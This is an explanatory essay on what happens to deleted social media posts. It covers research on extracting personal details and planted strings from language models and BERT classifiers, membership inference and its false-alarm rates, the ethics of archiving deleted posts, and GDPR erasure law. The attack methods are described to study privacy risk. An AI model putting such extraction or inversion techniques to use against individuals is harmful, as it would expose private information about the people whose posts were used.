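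A copied block of personal details carries the most risk. Wei and colleagues gave each invented person a birthplace, university, birthday, email address and other details. After 16 copies, someone who already knew most of a person's details could use the 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller corpus to pick out the missing one almost every time. Someone who knew only the name did much worse. A model trained on paraphrased copies still revealed the details, and with many copies, the larger model answered name-only questions more accurately when trained on paraphrases than when trained on exact duplicates.

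The researchers also inserted chats under random usernames. After 64 copies, the model could match a description of a person to the right username from ten options up to 34% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. This is a concern for people who post under throwaway names, though few such accounts have their posts copied 64 times.

### Removing one person's data can expose another's

Removing some people's details from the training data and retraining can leave other people worse off, as Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They inserted real email addresses into Wikipedia text, each appearing once, and further trained GPT-2 XL, an older language model, on the result. They then prompted the model with 25,000 snippets of web text and recorded every email address it produced that was in the training data.

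Next the researchers removed those addresses and retrained from the original model. The new model produced other people's addresses that the previous one had not. The same prompts stopped producing new addresses after four rounds of removal. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To check whether this was chance, the researchers trained five more models without removing anything, and these revealed fewer new addresses. The addresses that surfaced later were already easy for the first model to predict, so they had been close to extractable.

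*The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) had already reported the same pattern in image classifiers, where removal was more than six times less effective than expected. Adding data can expose people too. In Borkar and colleagues' experiment, training on ten times as many addresses made the original ones up to about 7.5 times as likely to appear in the model's output. Training on new text could also make an earlier address extractable, usually because the new text contained a similar name. Of 177 addresses exposed this way, only 10 remained extractable when the researchers removed the overlapping text from the later training data.

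These experiments used a small body of text packed with addresses, which often follow a predictable pattern of name and company. That probably explains why a single copy was enough here but not in the Hubble models. The results don't show how often the same thing happens when a developer removes a few posts from a huge corpus, but they give developers a reason to test for other people's details after a removal, as well as those of the person who requested it.

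### Classifiers that output only a score

A safety classifier doesn't write text, so nobody can ask it to continue a deleted post. But its scores may still reveal something about its training data. Elmahdy, Inan and Sim (2022), in *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification*, tested this on BERT, which they trained on 10,000 Reddit posts to predict which of 100 subreddits each came from. They planted a string of ten random words in the training data, labeled as belonging to the rarest subreddit. Afterwards they gave the classifier the first nine words and tried every possible tenth word, looking for the one that made it most confident of that label:

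guess = the word *v* that maximizes P(label | first nine words, *v*)

With 100 copies of the string, the correct word was among the top 100 guesses in 90% of runs, compared with 0.6% for random guessing. With ten copies, the rate fell to 10%. The method recovered the last two words in at most 30% of runs and never recovered three. It also depended on helper texts, which began with the same words but had different endings and labels. Without them, the rate was only 10% even with 100 copies. An ordinary commenter would not have planted helper texts before a researcher collected the comment.

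Someone with the classifier's weights can do a little better. In *Deconstructing Classifiers*, Elmahdy and Salem (2023) reattached the part of BERT that predicts missing words, used it to suggest candidate words, and ranked them with the classifier. With five copies of each planted sentence in Reddit data, the correct word's median rank across 14 sentences was about 700. The best rank was 19th, for the last word of "King James is the best", which is easy to guess anyway. For "My social security number is 1974", the number ranked 847th with five copies and 48th with 100.

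Zhang, Hidano and Koushanfar (2022) report a stronger result in *Text Revealer*. They used GPT-2 to write fluent text on the classifier's subject, adjusted it according to the classifier's responses, and say that this accurately reconstructed private training texts. But GPT-2 can write plausible sentences about most subjects by itself, so the important figure is how much more of a text the method recovers from a classifier trained on that text than from one that was not.

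This suggests that nobody could recover the invented comment from a classifier that trained on it once or twice. A classifier with only two labels, such as "at risk" and "not at risk", would probably reveal even less than one with 100. But classifiers built with fastText, like those trained on Reddit moderators' removals, store a readable list of the words they learned, so a username from one comment can remain in that list. Some newer safety classifiers, including Google's ShieldGemma, are also exceptions because they start from language models that generate text. People who can download such a model may be able to prompt it for text directly, which the BERT experiments did not test.

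Membership inference is a more realistic risk, because it needs only the model's scores. Shokri and colleagues developed it on classifiers, including some trained on hospital records, and *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) is about safety classifiers. Safety classifiers often train for several passes over a small dataset, and Hayes and colleagues found that repeated passes made membership easier to detect in language models. Membership alone can also reveal private information, such as that someone had asked for help, if the dataset consists of posts from people in crisis.

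### Proving that a post was used

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 candidate posts was in a model's training data. A test flags 10% of the posts that were in the data and only 0.1% of those that were not. Among a million candidates, there are 1,000 members, and the test flags 100 of them. It also flags 999 of the 999,000 others. So only 100 of its 1,099 positive results are right, or about 9%. Gulati and Wunder give the general formula, where π is the share of members, *t* the share of members that the test catches and *f* the false-alarm rate:

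share of positives that are right = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*)

For 90% of the positives to be correct at the same catch rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 90,000. A negative result lowers the chance that a post was in the data only from 0.1% to 0.09%, because the test misses 900 of the 1,000 members.

A test with an excellent AUC can still produce many false positives when deleted records are rare. Gulati and Wunder's best tests for identifying deleted records had AUCs above 0.99, but in a projection to one deleted record per 100 others, only 37% to 79% of the records the tests flagged had been deleted. Those tests also required copies of the model from before and after the deletion, which an ordinary user would not have.

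Outside evidence can help more than a better test. If the author knows that the developer trained on an archive containing about half the candidate posts, a flag from the same test is 99% likely to be correct.

This calculation requires a known false-alarm rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that outsiders can't establish it for a commercial model, because they would have to retrain the model without the post and see how often the test still flagged it. Some researchers instead estimate the rate using texts written after the model's training data ended. But newer texts mention different events, so the test may be detecting a text's age rather than whether the model was trained on it. Gulati and Wunder had a similar problem with two groups of book excerpts, neither of which was in the extra training data. The AUC should have been near 0.5, but it was 0.257 for one model. It rose to 0.523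 when they compared excerpts from the same pool of books.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests also frequently raise false alarms on texts or images that merely resemble a training example. A developer accused of using the invented comment could reply that its model had learned from the person who quoted it, or from a similar comment by someone else with a worried sister.

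Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest preparing a test in advance. A forum could attach a random nine-digit number to a post before anyone copies it. Later, a tester would rank all billion possible numbers by how well the model predicts them. If the model did not train on the attached number, the chance that this number ranks among the top *k* is at most *k* divided by a billion. For the top 1,000, that is at most one in a million, and calculating it doesn't require retraining the model. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the wording, work similarly.

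The Hubble results suggest that a number that appears only once in the training data would usually leave too faint a trace to detect. A forum could put the same number on all of a user's posts, but anyone could use it to link those posts, including ones from throwaway accounts. The number also doesn't help with posts that archives have already copied.

Extracting a long, distinctive passage from a model is convincing evidence that it trained on that text, because it is very unlikely to produce such a passage by chance. But models memorize only a small share of posts, and the passage may have come from someone else's copy. For most deleted posts, the best evidence is the training files, so a post's author generally needs the developer's cooperation or a court order to find out.

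## The ethics of keeping what people took down

Researchers disagree about whether they should delete their copy of a post when its author deletes the original. On the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers, Shulman (2022) argued that anyone holding a deleted tweet must delete it too or make it inaccessible, and that very few do. Rebekah Tromble, who had just led a group drafting a code of conduct for research on platform data, replied that deleting a post from social media does not automatically oblige researchers to delete it from their datasets. Tromble was describing European law, so the reply does not settle what researchers ought to do when the law gives them a choice.

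The argument for deleting the copies runs as follows:

1. People keep a claim over what they write, even after they publish it.
2. By deleting a post, its author exercises that claim.
3. A surviving copy can harm the author.
4. So anyone who holds a copy should delete it.

### Whether authors keep a claim over public posts

Many researchers treat a public post as available for study, whatever happens to it later. *Effects of Algorithmic Visibility on Conspiracy Communities* (2025), which uses Pushshift's archive, defends its use of the data partly on the grounds that the posts were publicly visible when they were collected. On this view, users give up their claim to a post by publishing it.

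The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives a reason to doubt this. According to the theory, information should flow by the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Nissenbaum describes a flow by the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. The writer of the invented comment about three weeks without sleep told strangers about a drinking problem on a support forum where authors can take their comments down. A research archive brings in new recipients and changes the terms, because the writer can no longer withdraw the comment. Asking only whether the comment was public misses both changes, because it was public all along.

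Under the theory, the sister has a claim as well as the author, because the comment is partly about her and she didn't agree to any of this.

Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a new use of information can break existing norms and still be justified if it better serves important values or the purposes of the setting. Research that helped people with insomnia might qualify. But applying the theory requires knowing the norms, and users of the same site may not agree on them.

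Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed Twitter users about researchers' use of tweets in July 2016. Of the 268 respondents who mainly used public accounts, 61% had not known that researchers use tweets, and 65% thought researchers should need permission. Yet 53% would have agreed if a university researcher had asked, and only 14% would have refused outright. Fiesler told the University of Colorado Boulder (2018) that the lack of notice bothered people more than the research itself.

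Only 27% of respondents were uncomfortable with a study using one of their tweets, but 63% did not want researchers to use tweets they had deleted. The respondents were paid crowdworkers, nearly all in the United States, answering hypothetical questions. Reagle's interviewees, who had actually deleted posts, mostly did not mind surviving copies as long as nobody could identify who wrote them.

*Contextual Consent* (2017) describes earlier research in which many respondents felt that people who fail to protect their data have consented to its analysis. But people who don't understand the privacy settings, or who overshare by mistake, are especially likely to leave their posts unprotected, so a rule that treats public posts as consent would protect them least.

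A weaker version of the first premise therefore holds. People who post publicly can't expect that nobody will read or remember their posts, but most people seem to think that a person keeps some say over later uses of a post, particularly after deleting it.

### What researchers can infer from a deletion

The second premise is harder to defend in general, because people also delete posts to fix a typo or tidy a profile. Researchers can rarely find out why a post was deleted, because asking would mean telling its author that a stranger has it.

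Rocha-Silva, Nogueira and Rodrigues (2023), in *Passive data collection on Reddit*, treated every deletion as a sign that the author did not want the post available. They were studying abuse through phones and social media in long-distance relationships, and their search tool still showed posts that people had deleted from Reddit. Between January and March 2022 they collected posts from 2021, skipping any already gone. In May they checked the 1,292 relevant posts again and dropped another 44.

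The loss of 44 posts is small, but the full loss is larger because many authors would have deleted their posts before the collection began. The team also stopped checking for deletions once the analysis started, since losing posts midway could have compromised it, so a post deleted in June 2022 would have stayed in the study.

Other teams have handled deleted content differently. *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (2022) states that its researchers recovered nothing that users had willingly deleted. *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT* (2021) acknowledges that deleted posts persist in the archive it uses, and relies mainly on reporting aggregate results to limit the risk.

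When researchers don't know why someone deleted a post, deleting their own copy loses them one example if the author was only correcting a typo. Keeping it could do much more harm, and to someone other than the researchers, if the author was hiding a drinking problem from a relative. This is a good reason to honor private individuals' deletions by default, even though many of them mean very little.

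### How a deletion can point to a damaging post

A copy of a post becomes more dangerous when someone knows its author deleted the original. *Deceptive Deletions for Protecting Withdrawn Posts on Social Platforms* (Minaei, Mouli and colleagues, 2020) considered someone who searches everybody's deletions for blackmail material, and tested how well software could pick out the deleted tweets most likely to hurt their authors. A Twitter account called Fallait Pas Supprimer (roughly, "shouldn't have deleted it") was already publishing deleted tweets, including some by ordinary French users with fewer than a thousand followers.

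The researchers found that 92,326 of 300,000 tweets from Twitter's public sample had been deleted by January 2020. They selected deleted tweets with sensitive words about subjects such as health, religion and sex, and paid crowdworkers to judge whether a sample of them would damage the people who wrote them. With some tweets from an earlier project, this gave 4,028 labeled tweets, 1,690 of them damaging. They then trained the language model BERT to distinguish damaging tweets from the rest, giving it 200 newly labeled tweets in each of ten rounds. By the end, its F1 score was 75%, compared with 48% for guessing.

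The proposed defense hides damaging deletions among decoys. Volunteers would offer harmless posts for the platform to delete, and a second BERT model would choose those the searcher's classifier was most likely to mistake for damaging. The results below are for two decoys per damaging post.

| How the platform chooses decoys | Searcher's F1 score |
| --- | --- |
| No decoys | 75% |
| At random | 65% |
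| By testing up to 200 posts per round on the searcher's classifier | 42% |
| By testing any number of posts on it | 38% |

Deleting harmless posts as decoys makes any search for damaging deletions harder, but random decoys help much less than the same number of well-chosen ones. Choosing them well requires access to the searcher's own classifier, which a real blackmailer is unlikely to provide. Decoys also can't hide the most damaging posts, because no volunteer has written anything similar that they consider harmless. Nor do decoys stop a stalker who already knows the victim.

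The crowdworkers' labels are only a stand-in for what the people who posted the tweets would have found damaging. The sample is also unusual. When crowdworkers judged 150 tweets without sensitive words, they rated more than 97% harmless, so most deletions probably hide nothing of interest to a blackmailer. Still, the experiment supports the third premise. It also means that a research team that keeps deleted posts and marks them as deleted has already done part of a blackmailer's search. Deletion notices carry the same risk, since a dishonest recipient can use them to find the posts worth reading.

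Harm can also come from readers the author never expected. In an essay about archiving Black women's posts, published by the Social Science Research Council, the writer worries about what could happen "if the wrong people came looking for them". Such readers may have no interest in deletions, but an archive still helps them by gathering the posts in one place.

### Reasons to keep a copy

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow when someone else has a stronger interest in the copy. Politicians' deleted tweets are the clearest example. Politwoops, which grew out of a Dutch hackathon in 2010, automatically logged politicians' tweets and published the ones they deleted. The Sunlight Foundation, a US transparency group, launched an American version in 2012. Twitter objected within days, and Sunlight agreed to have people screen out trivial deletions such as corrected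 typos.

In 2015, Twitter cut off data access for the American version of Politwoops, a site that published politicians' deleted tweets. The Sunlight Foundation's *Eulogy for Politwoops* (2015) argued that members of Congress should not expect the same privacy as private citizens, because elected officials' public statements are a matter of public record. Twitter later shut out versions of the site in 30 other countries. Motherboard quoted Twitter as saying that being unable to delete a tweet would be terrifying, and that "no one user is more deserving of that ability than another."

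It is fair for Twitter to let both a senator and a teenager take down a tweet from its own website. But people who saw the two tweets don't therefore have to treat them alike. Voters judge senators partly on what they say, so a senator who could erase an embarrassing position from every record would have a power over voters that the teenager does not have over anyone.

Twitter did not hold to the principle for long. The Christian Science Monitor's *Twitter revives Politwoops, the tool that preserves politicians' deleted tweets* reports that Twitter restored Politwoops after reaching an agreement with the groups behind it, and that the company had also worked with the Library of Congress to archive everything on the platform. The news organization ProPublica took over the American version in November 2016, which lasted until a change to Twitter's API stopped the tracking. Willis (2023) announced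 its end in *After a decade of tracking politicians' deleted tweets, Politwoops is no more*.

Evidence of atrocities may be an even stronger reason to keep copies. A platform might remove a video of soldiers killing prisoners because it breaks a rule on graphic violence, and the person who filmed it may be dead or in hiding and unable to upload it again. If everyone with a copy deleted it too, the soldiers would benefit most. The argument for honoring deletions doesn't apply here, because the author didn't delete the video. It would apply, at least formally, if one of the soldiers had posted the video and then taken it down, but a wish to avoid prosecution is a poor reason to destroy evidence.

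The dead prisoners' families may want only a court to see the video. *Ethical Wednesdays*, by WITNESS Media Lab, which works with eyewitness video, discusses what archives owe the people who filmed such footage and the people in it, and identifies footage shot by perpetrators as especially difficult. Preserved evidence is also of limited use if it is mislabeled. The piece relays a story from a library conference about the scholar Safiya Noble, who could not find racist images in a large database because somebody had cataloged them as "black history".

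Archivists of protest movements must weigh similar interests. Documenting the Now, a project that builds tools for preserving social media, developed around activism against police shootings. Its white paper, *Ethical Considerations for Archiving Social Media Content Generated by Contemporary Social Movements* (2018), discusses how far traditional archival practice applies to such material. Protesters' posts may record events that official reports leave out, but they may also show who was there, which could be why someone deleted them.

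Researchers also have reason to keep copies because other people need the data to check their results. Elmas's rebuilt Twitter datasets show how much the missing posts can matter. Under Tromble's draft code, researchers would justify how long they keep data by weighing users' rights against needs such as replication. This approach is sensible because replication doesn't require publishing the posts. A few people checking a study can read them under supervision, and researchers can delete the copies on a set date.

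People who receive threats may need proof of them after the sender or the platform has taken them down. The same posts can help train classifiers that protect others, and examples of severe abuse are hard to replace.

Professional guidance mostly leaves researchers and archivists to balance these interests themselves. GWU Libraries' *Building Social Media Archives* warns archivists that their ethical commitments will conflict, and suggests starting small. NYU's *Guidelines for Preserving New Forms of Scholarship* is more cautious about posts an archive picks up automatically with an online publication, and advises leaving them out if there is doubt about individual rights or safety. AoIR has issued three versions of its guidelines since 2002, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics*. Asikin-Garmager, Ashraf and Zia (2025), in *AoIR Ethics In Action*,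 describe the guidelines' goal as supporting ethical decision-making. Rocha-Silva and colleagues followed the guidelines by asking permission only from the people they wanted to quote.

### Whether a reason to keep a post is a reason to train on it

Most of these reasons depend on somebody reading the post. Voters need the senator's exact words and the date, and a court needs to know where a video came from. A language model trained on the same material can't reliably provide either, since it may garble a quotation or attribute it to the wrong person. So a right to keep a deleted post as a record does not, on its own, include a right to train a model on it. Training a safety classifier on abuse is different, because the training itself serves to protect people.

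One could object that training is the milder use. In Fiesler and Proferes's survey, 37% of respondents were uncomfortable with a researcher reading their tweet, but only 17% were if a computer program analyzed it and no researcher read it. 47% were uncomfortable if their tweet was one of a few dozen, compared with 21% if it was one of millions. A language model's training corpus is larger still, and nobody has to read any particular post in it.

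These answers give developers less support than they might seem to. The survey covered academic studies, not commercial systems that write text and occasionally repeat what they learned. Some respondents also said they would object to other people profiting from their tweets. Opinions from 2016 may have changed since people began using chatbots.

A developer could add that one comment among trillions of words has almost no influence on the model. If so, leaving it out would do the model almost no harm, and the main burden on the developer would be the work of finding it. The developer has a stronger case for keeping a whole category of posts that would be hard to replace, such as the racist tweets that disappeared with suspended accounts.

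Training a model on a post also limits what a developer can do with that post later. An archive can lock a file for ten years, show it only to approved readers, or delete it after a complaint. A developer can do the same with the training files, but can't lock whatever a finished model's weights retain from a single post.

### Restrictions that archives could borrow

Archivists have long used compromises of this kind for letters and diaries. When people donate their papers, they sign a deed of gift, a contract that can set who may read them, how long they stay closed, and what happens to embarrassing material. In *Some Thoughts on Ethics and DocNow*, Jules (2016) points out that Twitter signed such an agreement when it gave its tweets to the Library of Congress. The people who wrote the tweets had no comparable say. Jules finds this especially unfair because the donors of physical papers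 have mostly been privileged and white, while people of color are among the heaviest users of Twitter.

Jules rejects the "collect it all" approach. A contract with every user would be impossible for a collection of millions of tweets, but archivists could impose similar restrictions on themselves. They might close a collection for five, ten or fifteen years, or destroy it after one, three or five. They could also let people opt out, though Jules notes that people first need to know the collection exists. How well these measures work depends heavily on who wrote the post and who else it affects.

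### A senator's tweet

If a senator tweets support for a bill and deletes the tweet an hour later, after a call from party leaders, the tweet should stay public, with the senator's name and the date. Closing the record for ten years would defeat its purpose, since a US senator's term lasts six years. Allowing removal on request would also defeat it, because the senator would ask for the tweet to be removed.

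A rule that allows keeping officials' deleted posts still needs limits. ProPublica's *Politwoops* tracked only public officials and candidates. It stopped tracking people once they were neither in office nor running, but kept showing the tweets they had deleted before then. It also considered removal requests from people who could show a security threat or another problem "beyond political impact or personal embarrassment". By that standard, it could remove a tweet revealing a senator's home address, but not an embarrassing tweet about a bill.

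Training a language model on the senator's deleted tweet would do little for accountability. The senator also has no strong complaint, because the tweet is already on public record. A developer who filters out deleted posts could drop this one too, and voters would lose nothing as long as the public record remained.

### A teenager's post about self-harm

Suppose a fifteen-year-old writes about self-harm on Reddit and deletes the post two days later. All three premises are strong here. The post is sensitive, and a fifteen-year-old is less likely than an adult to have foreseen who might read it.

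Removal on request would leave it to a teenager who took down a post to discover the archive, prove authorship and raise the subject again with strangers. Closing the record for fifteen years would protect a fifteen-year-old only until the age of thirty, when the archive would open and the writer might be applying for a job. If an archive holds such a post at all, destroying it after a fixed period is much better than opening it later.

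Restricted access may not fully protect deleted posts. *What Parents Can See* (2026) studied posts about AI companions on parenting and teenager subreddits without seeking the posters' consent. Its researchers considered asking impracticable, and it would have meant contacting many minors about sensitive disclosures. They paraphrased every excerpt and plan to release post IDs without the text or their labels, since a labeled collection would make it easier to profile individual teenagers. This is a thoughtful compromise, but the posts came from Arctic Shift, so someone with the IDs may be able to recover text there that a teenager has deleted from Reddit. The researchers will also release their codebook and code, which might help that person produce similar labels.

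Rocha-Silva and colleagues avoided the problem by using only posts whose authors gave their age as 18 or over. If everyone did this, researchers would learn less about teenagers in trouble, and classifiers might fail to recognize them. A reasonable middle course is to study teenagers' posts under restricted access while they are up, and delete the copies when their authors delete the originals. The study can keep its overall counts, which no longer identify anyone. Before training a new version of a classifier, its developers should remove the deleted posts and look for replacements from people who have agreed to help. Developers of general language models have no comparable need for these posts.

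### A banned user's threats

In the last case, a platform bans someone for repeatedly threatening a woman by name. The banned user has not deleted anything, so the second premise does not hold. The woman has the strongest interest in what happens to the threats. She may want a copy for the police and also want the threats removed from public view, especially if they mention where she lives.

A public archive would serve her badly, because anyone who searched for her name would find the threats. Restricted access suits this case much better. The platform or a trusted archive could keep the original for her, the police and a court, while researchers received a version without names or addresses. The researchers who released Reddit comments removed by moderators took a similar precaution for the people who wrote them. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* explains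 that these people may not want a research paper to permanently link them to their violation.

The banned user might later ask the people holding the data to erase everything. Whoever keeps the evidence should refuse for as long as the woman may need it, since deleting it would harm her and help the person who threatened her. A research team has less reason to refuse. Its classifier would be hardly any worse without one person's threats, and the user may have changed, or a hacker may have taken over the account and written the threats. If granting many such requests would make the classifier miss real threats, the team would have good grounds to keep the anonymized text.

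## Erasure law for archives and datasets

People in the European Union can sometimes force an organization to erase its copy of a post they deleted. This right comes from Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. People exercise it against a "controller", the person or organization that decides why and how to use the data. A forum that hosts a comment and an archive that copies it for its own purposes are separate controllers.

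Deleting a comment from the forum therefore doesn't count as an erasure request to the archive, which may not know the comment is gone. The author has to contact the archive separately. The archive then has a month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex. But in a 2024 ruling on a Hungarian case, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 17 sometimes requires controllers to erase data without a request. An archive that collected posts unlawfully can't keep them just because no author has complained.

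### The grounds and the exceptions

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the authorities that enforce the GDPR. Its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), a review of how organizations handle erasure requests, lists the six grounds on which a person can demand erasure. Some of these grounds would be more useful than others to someone who has deleted a post and wants an archive to erase its copy.

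| Ground | Use against an archive |
| --- | --- |
| The controller no longer needs the data for its purpose | Good once a study and any checks on it are over |
| The person withdraws consent, and no other legal basis applies | Rare, since archives seldom ask for consent |
| The person successfully objects to the use | Often the most promising |
| The controller used the data unlawfully | Good if, for example, it had no right to collect health information |
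| EU or national law requires erasure | Only where such a law exists |
| An online service collected the data from a child, based on consent | Mainly useful against the platform itself |

In one case, the Finnish authority decided that a person could have their personal data removed from an internet forum because they had been underage when they posted the messages.

Objecting is promising because archives and universities mostly rely on a public-interest task or their "legitimate interests" as their legal basis, and people can object to both based on their own situation. The writer of the invented comment about three weeks without sleep could explain that their sister might recognize them. The controller must then stop using the comment unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh the writer's. Researchers have an additional defense if they need the data for a task in the public interest,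 and some countries' laws further limit objections to research. If an objection succeeds, erasure should normally follow, so it makes sense to object and ask for erasure in the same message.

Even with a valid ground, a controller can refuse if it needs the data for one of five purposes:

- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation or an official task
- public health
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics
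- legal claims

A newspaper quoting a senator's deleted tweet could rely on the exemption for freedom of expression, and someone keeping threats for a court case could rely on the one for legal claims. Holders of datasets will mostly rely on the research exemption, which applies only if erasure would probably make the research impossible or "seriously impair" it.

### Telling others who hold a copy

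A controller that erases data must tell everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also name those recipients if the person asks. If it made the data public, it must take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers that the person wants their copies and links erased too. In the *Proximus* case (2022), a man wanted his number removed from telephone directories. The Court of Justice required a directory provider to tell other directories about his request and take reasonable steps to inform search engines.

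A university that erases a comment from a published dataset should tell the teams that downloaded it. This is easy if the teams had to register and nearly impossible if anyone could download the file anonymously. In that case, the university could at least publish a list of the post IDs it has removed.

It is less clear whether pressing a forum's delete button triggers these duties. The author may only want to tidy a profile, and the forum can't tell from the click whether they also want copies erased. A written request to the forum that cites Article 17 and lists the archives known to hold copies would be much clearer.

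### Proving who wrote a pseudonymous post

Under Article 11, controllers don't have to collect or keep extra information just to identify people who make requests. If a controller can show that it is unable to identify the requester, it doesn't have to erase anything until the requester supplies enough information to be identified.

If an archive has the invented comment with its made-up username, a passport wouldn't help its author prove they wrote it, because nothing in the archive connects the username to a legal name. Posting a code from the same account would be good proof, but only if the account still exists. Someone who closed the account might still have a confirmation email from the forum or a copy of their data downloaded before leaving.

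Erasing a person's records is harder if the dataset has numbers instead of usernames. EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft for public consultation, would have researchers agree in advance on how to handle this. For example, whoever replaced the names could keep the key and use it to find a person's records for other teams. Sant, Bajada and colleagues (2026), in *Response to the Public Consultation on the EDPB Guidelines 1/2026*, prefer an arrangement in which the recipient deletes the record without learning whose it is. They also warn that recipients may have renumbered the records, in which case the original numbers would no longer match.

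These arrangements suit hospitals, which know their patients. A team that scraped a forum never had the authors' names. It could still search its files for the sentence about the sister, but finding the sentence doesn't show who wrote it. The team doesn't have to insist on proof of authorship, and it would be sensible to ask for less when the copy is only a training example than when it is evidence of a threat.

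Removing usernames doesn't necessarily take a dataset outside the GDPR. The test is whether somebody could realistically identify the author, and a long account of a divorce may contain enough detail to make that possible.

### Which archives count as research

The EDPB proposes six factors for deciding whether a project is scientific research. The project should follow a systematic method and ethical standards, produce results that others can check, and have independent, qualified researchers. It should also aim to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and have the potential to contribute something new. A project that meets all six is presumed to be scientific research, and if it doesn't, the people running it have to justify calling it that.

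Companies can qualify, as in the example of a start-up that studies bias in generative AI with a university, submits the project to ethical review and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. A retailer that analyzes its customers' purchases for its own marketing does not qualify, because it shares no results and only wants to sell more.

An archive that serves many projects can also qualify if its operator applies similar standards when deciding what to collect and who may use it. The EDPB gives the example of a public agency that holds data on school pupils. Researchers apply with a detailed plan, sign confidentiality agreements and work on the agency's system. They can download totals but not pupils' records. An archive that lets anybody download every Reddit comment has almost none of these restrictions.

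Controllers may keep data for future studies in a particular area, but the EDPB doesn't accept storage for unspecified "scientific research". For a hate-speech dataset, "research on online harassment" might be a specific enough purpose, but general research about Reddit would not be. Controllers must also regularly review whether they still need the data.

Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* (2026) records that the consultation ended on 25 June. Many respondents objected to the six factors. Sant and colleagues argue that regulators shouldn't define science at all, since exploratory or citizen-led projects may be legitimate even if they fail conventional tests. FIRE, another respondent, does not want data protection authorities to peer-review research. Privacy Next's *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 1/2026 on Processing of Personal Data* also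 objects to the timing, because legislators were already considering changes to the GDPR.

*Response by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2026) argues that the GDPR deliberately defines research broadly and includes privately funded work. CIPL, a think tank funded by a law firm and more than 80 companies, fears that factors such as peer review and independence will become requirements. It also asks for an example of research by company scientists that qualifies without help from a university. This is a reasonable request, because the start-up in the draft has a university partner.

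The objection about citizen-led research matters most for archives such as Arctic Shift, which researchers use but which is open to everyone. Under the draft, its operators could still argue that they support research, but they would have to explain why access needs no conditions, which would be difficult for posts about suicide or addiction.

### Whether a deleted post is still "manifestly made public"

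The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and a few other subjects. A controller needs a specific exception to use this information. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", and researchers who collect social media posts often need that exception. The invented comment would probably count as health data because it mentions sleeplessness and drinking.

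The EDPB sets a high threshold for deciding that people have made their own information public. Researchers should check the platform's settings and make sure people chose to post publicly. They should also check who posted the information, since a friend's mention of someone's illness doesn't count as that person making it public. In one example, psychologists use young adults' public profiles to study social media and wellbeing. They replace the names, inform people through the platform and let them object.

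CIPL accepts the threshold but says checking individual posts would be unworkable for large AI projects. It prefers to assess a platform's settings as a whole. This works reasonably well for establishing that users chose to post publicly, but not for finding posts about other people. Sant and colleagues point out that researchers can't find such posts without first collecting and reading them. They suggest screening new data in a separate, restricted system and quickly deleting whatever the team has no right to use.

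The draft does not address whether the exception still applies after the author deletes the post. The exception covers data which "are manifestly made public", which could describe either a past act or a present state. If it describes a past act, the exception survives deletion because the author did publish the post, but if it describes a present state, the exception ends when the post comes down. The EDPB tests whether the person intended, by a clear action, to reach the general public. Deleting a post is an equally clear action to withdraw it from the public, which favors the present-state reading, at least for new uses. AIBILI (2026), a Portuguese biomedical research organization, asked for a statement that posting on social media does not authorize unrestricted later use, which would support the same conclusion.

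A team that collected the comment while it was public therefore has a fair argument for finishing its study. Someone who takes it from an archive years after its deletion has a much weaker argument, and would be safer relying on a national law that permits research with sensitive data.

The exception for public data lifts only the special ban on using sensitive data. It isn't one of the five reasons for refusing erasure, so even a post that still counts as public may have to be erased if its author asks.

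### When erasure would seriously impair research

The EDPB wants controllers to judge each erasure request separately and refuse only in limited circumstances. Losing one person's data will rarely matter in a study with data on a great many people. Refusal is easier to justify in a small study where each person affects the result, or while researchers are still tracking a trend over time. The EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026), a short summary for researchers, repeats that they must read the exemption from erasure narrowly.

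The draft's only worked example of a refusal is odd. An institute is studying the history of an open-source program whose records name every contributor. A developer who has changed his first name asks the institute to delete an entry that shows his old one. The institute refuses because it needs to show who was involved at each point.

Andersen (2026), in *Response to Public consultation on EDPB Guidelines 1/2026*, objects that this is a request for a correction, and that the institute could use a code for each developer as long as it links the entries correctly. This is a good criticism, because the institute doesn't need the old name if a code would serve the study equally well. The example also offers little guidance on social media posts, where the author usually wants the text removed, not just the name.

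Andersen, who studies prostate cancer, also thinks the draft underestimates the harm that erasure can do late in a project. While a team is still recruiting, it can replace someone who drops out. Once a paper is under peer review, removing one participant means redoing the analysis, and reviewers may have to start again. After publication, deletion can prevent others from checking the results. Andersen wants the final guidelines to take the stage of the project into account. She also objects to the phrase "strictly necessary", because the GDPR requires only that the data be "necessary".

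The stage of the research does matter, though less for a large collection of posts than for a medical study. Rerunning a script on 99,999 tweets instead of 100,000 may take an afternoon. The more serious problem is that nobody could then reproduce the published figures exactly. Sant and colleagues suggest keeping a locked copy for checking the published analysis and leaving the post's author out of future ones. This still partly refuses the erasure request, so the team would need to show why it needs the locked copy and for how long. But it is much better for the post's author than leaving the post in a public download.

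Meta argues that controllers should consider the combined effect of many requests, and whether the remaining data would still be complete and representative. Losses in rebuilt Twitter datasets show that this combined effect can be a problem. The Founta dataset would lose 22.5% of its examples if everyone who wrote the deleted tweets in it demanded erasure.

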